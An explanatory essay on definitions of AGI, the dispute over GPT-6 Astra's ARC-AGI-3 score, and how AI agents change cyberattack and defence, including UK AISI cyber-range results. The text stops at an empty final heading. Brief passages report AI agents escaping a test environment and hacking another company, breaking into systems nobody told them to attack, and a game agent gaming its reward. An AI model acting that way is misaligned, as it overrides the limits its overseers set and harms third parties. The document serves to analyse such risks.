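# Would artificial general intelligence change the risks to cybersecurity and society?

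## What is artificial general intelligence, and how does it differ from narrow AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. This definition follows *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND. Other researchers use stricter, looser or entirely different criteria, which is one reason they disagree about whether AGI already exists. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001, as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do.

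Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. A spam filter is narrow, and so is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than the world's top scientists. General-purpose AI means today's broad models, which do many kinds of task but unevenly. ChatGPT, for example, can translate a contract, write a short program and explain a poem. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AGI would go further. A single system could, for example, do the desk work of an accountant, a software engineer and a paralegal as well as a skilled employee, and learn a fourth job on request. Superintelligence (SI) is AI far beyond the best people in nearly all fields, as if AlphaFold's lead over biochemists extended to law, engineering and military planning. Since autumn 2026 the US government has also used "SI" more loosely,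 to mean today's frontier AI.

### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Writers on AGI often confuse three properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, skill is how well it does them, and autonomy is how much it does without a person directing it. Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player but can only play chess, so it has extreme skill and almost no breadth. ChatGPT in 2023 had great breadth but modest skill on most tasks. A car that drove itself anywhere without help would have skill and autonomy, but Morris and colleagues would still class it as narrow.

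Autonomy can be graded separately from ability, on a scale that runs from a tool that a person fully controls, through a consultant that acts only when asked, to a fully autonomous agent. In current usage, an AI agent is a model that plans and carries out many steps with software tools and little supervision. A developer could build an AGI and still choose to run it as a consultant. Greater ability makes more autonomy practical, but people decide how much to grant.

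Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be autonomous. OpenAI's charter requires autonomy, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while RAND's definitions do not. A system that did excellent work in every office job, but only under step-by-step instruction, would count as AGI under RAND's definitions but not under OpenAI's.

Breadth also comes in degrees, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide it into five levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues sort systems into only two categories, narrow and general. The objection is fair, because a model that handles text, images and code but cannot learn a new trade fits neither category well.

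### Three ways of defining AGI

**Economic work.** Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also from RAND, define AGI primarily as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Their report synthesizes other people's research, and they disclose that language models drafted most of its prose under human review. The definition is appealing because it refers to something people can observe and care about, but it leaves "most" vague and includes no list of tasks.

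Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price, and that economic value appears only once somebody deploys a system. Law or caution could therefore keep a fully capable machine from ever meeting an economic definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues deal with the deployment problem by separating three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when products and workflows use it; and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. Two forecasters can give very different dates for "AGI" and both be right if they mean different moments.

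**Levels of performance.** Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to define artificial general intelligence as a series of levels rather than a single threshold. They rate a general system by the minimum skill it shows across most cognitive tasks, and they compare it only with adults who have the skill in question. For example, they compare a model's English prose with that of fluent writers.

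| Level | Minimum skill | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

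Morris and colleagues think their "Competent AGI" level best fits most older ideas of AGI. They provide no test for assigning levels and deliberately leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass, so two careful assessors could place the same model at different levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds the concern that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision of the levels remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the levels.

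**A battery of human abilities.** Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and borrow their method from psychology. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests on about a century of statistical work on ability tests, divides human intelligence into broad abilities. They select ten and give each a weight of 10%:

- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
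- reasoning about new problems;
- working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval;
- visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

A total of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

Unlike the other two approaches, this one produces a number. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* puts GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI", but because the score weights its components equally, it doesn't show how hard the missing half is. The arithmetic also allows a system to score 90% without being able to store anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not predict automation or economic effects. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, finds that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

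Sarma and colleagues list several alternatives to these three definitions. One requires a system to match the best human professionals, rather than typical ones, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another requires only the ability to automate nearly all AI research and development. "Transformative AI" is defined by having an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, regardless of its abilities.

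### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history, not a measurement. That fits what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024, when he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, posted more bluntly that "AGI has arrived", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*.

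Astra's score of 99.9% on a test called ARC-AGI-3 accompanied these claims. The test consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid, with no stated rules or goal. Players have to try actions to work out what they do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. It set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished a level. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than that baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best verified score at about 0.5% in March 2026 and 7.8% in July, the latter from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

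ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which produced the lower score, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

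Remembering affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for the richer set-up weeks earlier. It attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to the official harness and showed the model solving all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning. Outside work also suggests that the harness affects scores. Zeng and colleagues built one in which models write each game's rules as a program and test it. With it, two older Anthropic models reached about 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13% to 95%. Those figures are self-reported, and the team reran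 weak games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Even so, they suggest that the 99.9% score is not due to Astra alone.

The 62.7% figure is the one to use for comparing models. It is still an enormous jump from Sol's 7.8% in the same harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The 99.9% figure shows what a developer can get out of Astra with features that OpenAI offers to everyone.

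Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter, and in OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called it the best model the foundation had ever tested. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its test have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life, and the foundation warned when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

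Whether Astra counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that breadth was the key property and that language models already had enough of it, so by their definition Astra and its predecessors are AGI. Under DeepMind's framework, Astra counts as general, but its level can't be determined from a set of puzzle games. Whether it meets the economic definition is unclear, because OpenAI published no Astra result on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). There is also no Astra result for the human-ability battery, as Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page.

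Newer models have not ended the argument. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the December 2026 results, again with a provider adapter. Gaining the last tenth of a percentage point does not address the foundation's reasons for caution, which concern what the games leave out.

### Jagged ability

Researchers call a system's abilities "jagged" when the system excels at some tasks and fails at others that people find no harder. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, an ability any schoolchild has.

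Astra is also jagged. TNW reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, it invented far fewer answers than the model it replaced and did better at long stretches of knowledge work, but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value. Later releases show the same pattern. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on a coding test by 69.9% to 65.5% and more than doubled its score at controlling a simulated robot, but trailed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on business workflows. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI".

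An average score or a single label hides how uneven an AI system's abilities are. Because of this unevenness, the order in which abilities arrive can matter for safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues conclude more broadly that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined, and that cybersecurity is one of the areas where this is likely.

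### Four terms from cybersecurity

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can abuse, and an exploit is a working method of abusing it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only those who install it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that, in testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser. Finding such a flaw helps defenders if Firefox's developers hear of it first and users update quickly, but it helps attackers if they turn it into an exploit before then.

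The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack systems compared with protecting them. A tool that speeds up the search for flaws does not by itself shift the balance, since both sides can search. Much depends on who has the tool and on whether patches reach users faster than exploits do.

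## Does generality add risk of its own, or do particular abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system becomes more dangerous simply by becoming more general. Some think the danger lies in particular abilities, such as writing exploits, and in how people use them. Others think breadth adds a danger of its own, because one system could do work that used to take a team. If only particular abilities matter, governments can test models for a list of them and ignore the question of AGI, but those tests could miss some of the danger if breadth matters too.

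### The case for particular abilities

*Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper by the UK Government Office for Science, attributes a model's risks to its capabilities and its use, "not the breadth of tasks at which it can match human performance". The Office reasoned that a model with uneven abilities might not count as AGI but could still do serious harm, so a government waiting for AGI would overlook that danger. The paper drew on more than 50 experts and does not state government policy.

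The Office also wrote five scenarios for 2030, and a company claims to have built AGI in only one of them. In another, moderately capable models are enough for criminals to clone voices, run scams and steal trade secrets on a scale that the authorities struggle to handle. The scenarios are meant for planning rather than forecasting, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They trace harm mainly to deployment, meaning what people and organisations allow a system to do. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves a task, from power, which is its ability to change the world. A model capable of drafting a perfect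 payment order has power only if a bank connects it to the payment system and nobody checks the orders.

They developed the point in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and its use changed world politics at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because no particular level of ability marks its arrival and its effects depend on years of product development and adoption. On this view, a company's announcement that it has built AGI is no reason to change safety measures.

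Their remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Phishing messages, for example, trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against these messages whether a person or a model wrote them. The alternative is to keep dangerous models out of circulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, objects that this approach relies on a single point of control, and that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. Thompson had accepted their account of AI's slow economic effects but not their account of its risks, arguing that AI can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers.

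A different objection is that AGI is a poor concept for thinking about security. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI companies and defence contractors profit from stories about superintelligent machines. He argues that these stories distract from more ordinary problems, such as commanders who expect too much of automated systems and officers who depend on AI so heavily that their skills decay. He points to cybersecurity, where talk of catastrophic warfare has drawn attention away from everyday espionage.

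The warning about incentives is sound, but people can profit from a claim that is true. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI near zero because he defines it as a single system that exceeds human ability in all areas. A system that only matched people at most desk work would fall far short of that definition, but it would still raise the question of what risk its breadth adds.

### Four ways breadth could add risk

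People who worry about AGI often begin with scale. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, RAND vice president Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to one million programmers, each as good as the top 1%. That would be alarming, but a narrow coding system could supply this one skill at the same scale, so the argument that generality adds risk of its own needs other support.

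Generality may add risk of its own because a single system could combine steps that used to need several specialists. To break into a company's network and profit from it, somebody has to research the staff, find a flaw, write or adapt an exploit, move from the first computer to the valuable ones, and sell or ransom what is there. Few people can do all of that. An attacker who can't needs partners, and partners want a share of the money, make mistakes when handing over work, and sometimes talk to the police. These difficulties help protect companies from attack, and an attacker with a system that could do every step would no longer face them.

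A system that is competent at everything can add a great deal of risk without being the best at anything, because it can supply the one skill an attacker lacks. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and an attacker has a 90% chance of success at four of them but only 10% at the fifth. The whole attack succeeds about 7% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.1). Raising the weak step to 90% raises the total to 59% (0.9⁵), nine times as much. The example could also support the view that particular abilities matter, since the whole increase comes from improving one.

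Agents can already link many steps in some kinds of work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google's May 2026 claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. The five writers still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

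Skills can also carry over from one field to another, which engineers call transfer learning. The Office explained in the UK government paper that developers now take a large pre-trained model and adapt it to new fields. Harmful skills can carry over along with useful ones. A company that trains a model to repair software teaches it to recognise errors in code, and some of those errors are vulnerabilities. The model can therefore gain a harmful skill that its developers did not intend and may not think to test for.

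The Office acknowledged part of this problem when it wrote that more general systems are harder to evaluate for every possible use before release. That difficulty comes from breadth itself, which fits poorly with the Office's claim about where risk comes from. However, abilities carry over between fields only to a limited extent. OpenAI's GPT models learned language before basic mathematics, and the uneven results of GPT-6 Astra suggest that strength in one field still doesn't guarantee strength in another.

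Breadth also affects whether a system assists people or replaces them. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who inspect the vehicle, secure the load, keep food cold and deal with customers and paperwork as well as driving. A system that can only drive leaves the other duties to the driver. In an office, the other duties are mostly reading, writing and talking, so a general system could do those too, and the employer would no longer need the person.

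Replacing employees with AI affects more than wages, because an employee can notice that an instruction is illegal and refuse or report it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in charge, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. But they also call letting AI systems do larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation" and accept that this would make the systems harder to control.

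Finally, a general system may pursue a goal by routes that its makers did not foresee, including actions that its operator forgot to rule out. Narrow systems do this too. In a boat-racing game, one AI player learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. This harmed nobody because the program could only steer a boat in a game. An AI agent with a web browser, an email account and the ability to run code has many more routes to its goal, and some of them affect strangers. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026), agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their test environment and hacked another company.

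Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an agent's access is a human decision. They recommend the old security rule of least privilege, which gives each user only the access the job requires. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, disputes that control is enough without alignment, which means matching the system's aims to those of its developers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their position somewhat since the agent incidents of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they still blame inadequate precautions, but they write that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and that control will keep pace with growing abilities only if companies and governments invest in it.

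### Mass phishing

One way to separate the effect of breadth from the effect of ability is to ask whether people could cause the same harm as a general system by coordinating narrow tools, each of which may be extremely skilled but only at its own step. If they could, the harm doesn't depend on breadth.

Separate, specialized tools are enough for mass phishing. One tool collects names and employers from social media, another writes the messages, a third sends them and a fourth tries the stolen passwords. A person has to connect these tools only once, because the same routine then works on the next million targets. A general system would therefore save the criminal very little coordination. Criminals also ran phishing campaigns long before language models existed.

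Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to argue that the danger lies in how someone combines harmless steps. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so they trust filters and browser protections more than the model's refusals. Someone who thinks generality matters would point out that the attacker combines the steps in this example, while a general system might do that itself. It could also talk with each victim, answer awkward questions and change its story if a bank clerk became suspicious.

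That would make phishing more profitable, but it would increase an existing risk rather than create a new kind. If one model handles the whole campaign, the company that runs it also has a record of every step and a better chance of recognising the fraud.

### A network intrusion by an unskilled attacker

Narrow tools could do part of this harm, since software exists for many of the steps and some of it is very good. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor cite fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software to make it fail. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anybody can download them. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of fuller access to their own systems. But the change was not painless, and Narayanan and Kapoor recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

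But working through a company's network is harder than taking a website offline. An intruder has to figure out whether a flaw is usable, why a stolen password failed or which of 500 computers holds the payroll, and then decide what to do next. A skilled coordinator could make those decisions, use narrow tools for the rest and cause just as much damage as a general system. An unskilled coordinator would have to hire help. Generality therefore affects how many people can carry out such an attack more than how much damage each attack does. Mitre warned of a related danger, a "malicious mentor" that explains to non-experts, step by step, how to develop dangerous weapons.

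Defenders of the abilities view can reasonably reply that the system needs breadth only within hacking. It could know nothing about law, medicine or poetry and still guide a beginner through every step. On this view, a government should test whether a model can complete an intrusion and need not ask whether it is an AGI. This is good advice about testing, but it doesn't explain where the ability would come from. Reading documentation, planning and recovering from mistakes are useful in almost every office job, so developers have reason to improve them even if nobody wants a better hacking tool. The ability to complete an intrusion could therefore be a by-product of general progress.

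Resilience is also a weaker answer here than it is for phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers, unlike businesses, can use a new tool without slow organisational change. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies do need that change, and Narayanan and Kapoor list them among the institutions at real risk. Their account of slow adoption implies that such defenders will often lag behind attackers. The two researchers want AI-assisted testing of these institutions' defences and wider rewards for experts who report flaws, but describe government policy on resilience so far as "underwhelming".

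### The replacement of most office work

Narrow tools with human coordinators could not replace most office work, although they could still eliminate many jobs. In another scenario in the UK government paper, technology companies adapt general models into fairly narrow systems for particular tasks. By 2030 these systems have reduced employment in fields such as accounting, IT and transport, and the public is angry. But an office job includes many small tasks, some of which come up only once. People would have to build a tool for each task and pass the work from one tool to the next. They would be office workers too, so the more of them were needed, the less office work the tools would have replaced.

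Whether generality adds risk of its own is partly a matter of definition. The more important difference between narrow and general systems is whether people who lose their jobs to them can find other work. When a narrow tool takes over one task, workers can move to others. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this in *AGI is not a milestone* when they call humans "a moving target": as automation makes some tasks cheap, people turn to tasks that machines don't yet do. They expect much of this new work to consist of supervising AI. A system that could learn a new job as quickly as people do might take over the new jobs too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, considers the effect of AGI on jobs and wages unsettled. A crucial question, in its view, is whether demand for human labour can survive an abundant supply of AGI "workers".

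Narayanan and Kapoor would add that even a system able to do all this work would take decades to spread. Electric power brought little measurable productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

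Those figures predate today's agents and describe tools that people had to fit into their own routines. A system that could learn a company's routines might spread faster. The history of electricity can't settle whether it would, because a dynamo couldn't help its owner redesign the factory. The AI Futures Project rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

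### Testing for whole tasks

Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, recommends that anyone who expects a sudden change should name the specific milestone that would cause it, instead of saying "AGI", and explain why it would. Her examples include fully automated AI research and AI that is as adaptable as people. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position on self-improving AI. They doubt that it will improve at unlimited speed, but they favour an early-warning system for it, and they note that a developer could build AGI and still be far from self-improving AI, or the reverse.

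The cases of intrusion and office work suggest two more milestones. One is reached when an unskilled person completes a network intrusion without expert help, and the other when a system learns an unfamiliar job as fast as a new employee. Both are particular abilities in the Office's sense, because an evaluator can test for them. The Office proposed finding ways to measure memory, planning, autonomy and other abilities that most definitions of AGI require. But separate tests of each ability could all give reassuring results even if the combination was dangerous, so a list of abilities can replace an AGI threshold only if it includes whole tasks.

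## How would a general system change cyberattack and cyberdefence?

In March 2025, Jim Mitre asked the US Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee about a company whose next model could match a million top programmers. He warned that such a model could upset the balance between cyber offence and defence, and that AGI might allow a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a term from nuclear strategy for a first attack that leaves the enemy unable to hit back. In the cyber version, one country would be so good at finding and exploiting flaws that its enemy's defences would fail all at once.

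A general system that could do the work of a million programmers could be used to repair software as well as attack it. Attack and defence both involve a lot of programming, but they also involve decisions, permissions and waiting, which extra programmers don't necessarily speed up. The system's effect therefore depends on how much of each side's work it could take over.

### The stages of an attack

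An attack on an organisation usually has four stages: finding a target, getting in, spreading through the network, and achieving the intended effect, such as theft, ransom or disruption.

AI has greatly reduced the human work needed for the first stage of an attack. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they studied valuable targets and ran only crude automatic scans on everyone else. Agents can also search a small company's forgotten websites and old software, so obscurity no longer protects it. People still decide whom to attack, or at least what kind of victim to look for.

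Attackers need either a login or a software flaw to get in. Generative AI helps them steal logins by writing convincing phishing messages. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cites an academic estimate that it could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95%. Exploiting flaws is harder. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) describes a test at the University of California, Berkeley, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known vulnerabilities (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%), although an attacker with hundreds of flaws to try may need only one that works. In May 2026, Google researchers found what ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI & Quantum Computing* calls the first documented case of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google warned the software's maker before the criminals could launch their planned large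 attack.

Spreading through a network takes more judgement, because every network is different. The security firm GreyNoise investigated an AI-assisted campaign against users of PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, the attacker broke into at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries, but GreyNoise found that the attacker had administrator control of the wider network at only 12 of them, about 3%. The difference suggests that breaking in is easier to automate than spreading, although the attacker may not have wanted full control everywhere. But the FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers using AI agents had sometimes gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

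The last stage is easy to automate if the aim is to copy data. The FBI's warning described attacks on South Korean financial institutions that took personal information on about 67,000 people. Profiting from stolen data is harder, since someone usually has to find a buyer, bargain over a ransom or work out what a secret is worth. But in one operation that Amazon's researchers found, agents stole keys to commercial AI services, and those keys covered the cost of the models that searched for more keys. An attacker who could break encryption might skip some of these stages, but breaking it would depend on advances in mathematics or computing.

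### How autonomous real attacks are

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) finds that AI has increased the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. It describes an emerging trend of using agents to carry out several stages of an attack "with minimal human input" and gives two examples from 2026.

In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The campaign worked on devices with weak passwords and no second login check. In June, investigators described a laboratory where agents tested malicious code. The agents searched security research for new techniques, tried them against different security products and reported the results, so the people running the laboratory could make their malware harder to detect.

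Neither case was fully autonomous. In the February attack, AI made up for one person's lack of skill, but simple precautions would have stopped much of it. In the June case, the agents worked in a test environment on a task much like ordinary product testing. GAO took both cases from industry reporting, which covers only the attacks that security companies detect and choose to publish.

On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that it had responded to numerous incidents involving agent tools at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, but it did not give a number. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency's view that these tools let attackers go after more organisations, more quickly and by more routes, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the flaws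 they look for.

An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, which ExecutiveBiz also describes, may be the closest known case to full autonomy. Suspected Chinese operatives used freely available AI agents and gave each one a target and a technique. In 12 waves over four days, the agents compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli firm that investigated, called the attack "near-autonomous", but people chose the country and started the agents.

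Software is now doing more of the work between those human decisions. Google found an exposed server with a system that attackers had configured to study patches, prepare exploits and carry out attack steps without asking a person to approve each one. Google did not show that all of the exploits worked. A general system could probably take over the remaining steps, including the bargaining. But criminals and spies have little reason to let it choose the target, since the choice of target is usually the point of the attack. Separately, agents have broken into systems that nobody told them to attack.

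### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Investigators see only the traces that real attackers leave, so simulations give a better idea of what a model can do alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that this would take human experts 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

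AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success, in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had stalled in the ordinary IT part of that network.

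A small gain in reliability could produce the rise from three successes to six. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success, p, and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing all 32 is then p³². A completion rate of 30% implies that p is about 96.3% (0.3^(1/32)), and a rate of 60% implies about 98.4%. On an attack twice as long, the same improvement in p would raise the completion rate from 9% to 36%. Modest progress in planning and correcting mistakes could therefore cause a sudden rise in successful attacks.

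Real steps aren't equally hard, and a model that fails at one can often try again. If Mythos Preview had failed 3.7% of steps and stopped at its first failure, it would have completed about 18 steps on average, fewer than the 22 that AISI observed. That might mean the hardest steps came late, but ten attempts are too few to tell. Three successes in ten attempts are also consistent with a true completion rate from about 7% to 65%, so luck may explain part of the difference between the two versions.

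A more serious limitation is that The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Defenders can stop most long attacks even if they have only a small chance of catching the intruder at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 5% chance of catching and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. An attacker who never made a mistake would then complete only 19% of attacks (0.95³²), and one with a 60% completion rate on the undefended network would complete about 12%. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

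Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, objected on economic grounds, calculating that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, faster and more reliably than Mythos Preview. He added that its results on separate hacking challenges roughly followed the existing trend. In April his calculation was a good reason not to expect criminals to replace their experts at once, but the prices and success rates behind it have since changed.

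### A harder network

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected range, "Zero Energy". Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, extra protection for administrators and automatic security software. Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no attack route planted by its builders.

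GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the systems they met, tested them with experiments and built their own tools. They drew on cryptography, operating systems and network protocols, and AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges. Both Astra models are general-purpose rather than specialised hacking tools, so the result supports the view that skill at intrusion can come from general progress in AI.

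The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Bowley's comparison used a different range, but $168 would buy very little of a human expert's time, so his objection about cost no longer seems to hold.

The test still made several things easier for the attacker. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off, nobody was monitoring the network, and one important Windows protection was missing because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked the newest security updates. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Zero Energy also did not include cloud services, which most real companies use.

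AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This reasonably describes the models' abilities, since better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve their results. But the findings don't establish a minimum for what the models could do to a real company, because the router error and the absence of defenders helped them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test doesn't show AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

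### How fast cyber ability is growing

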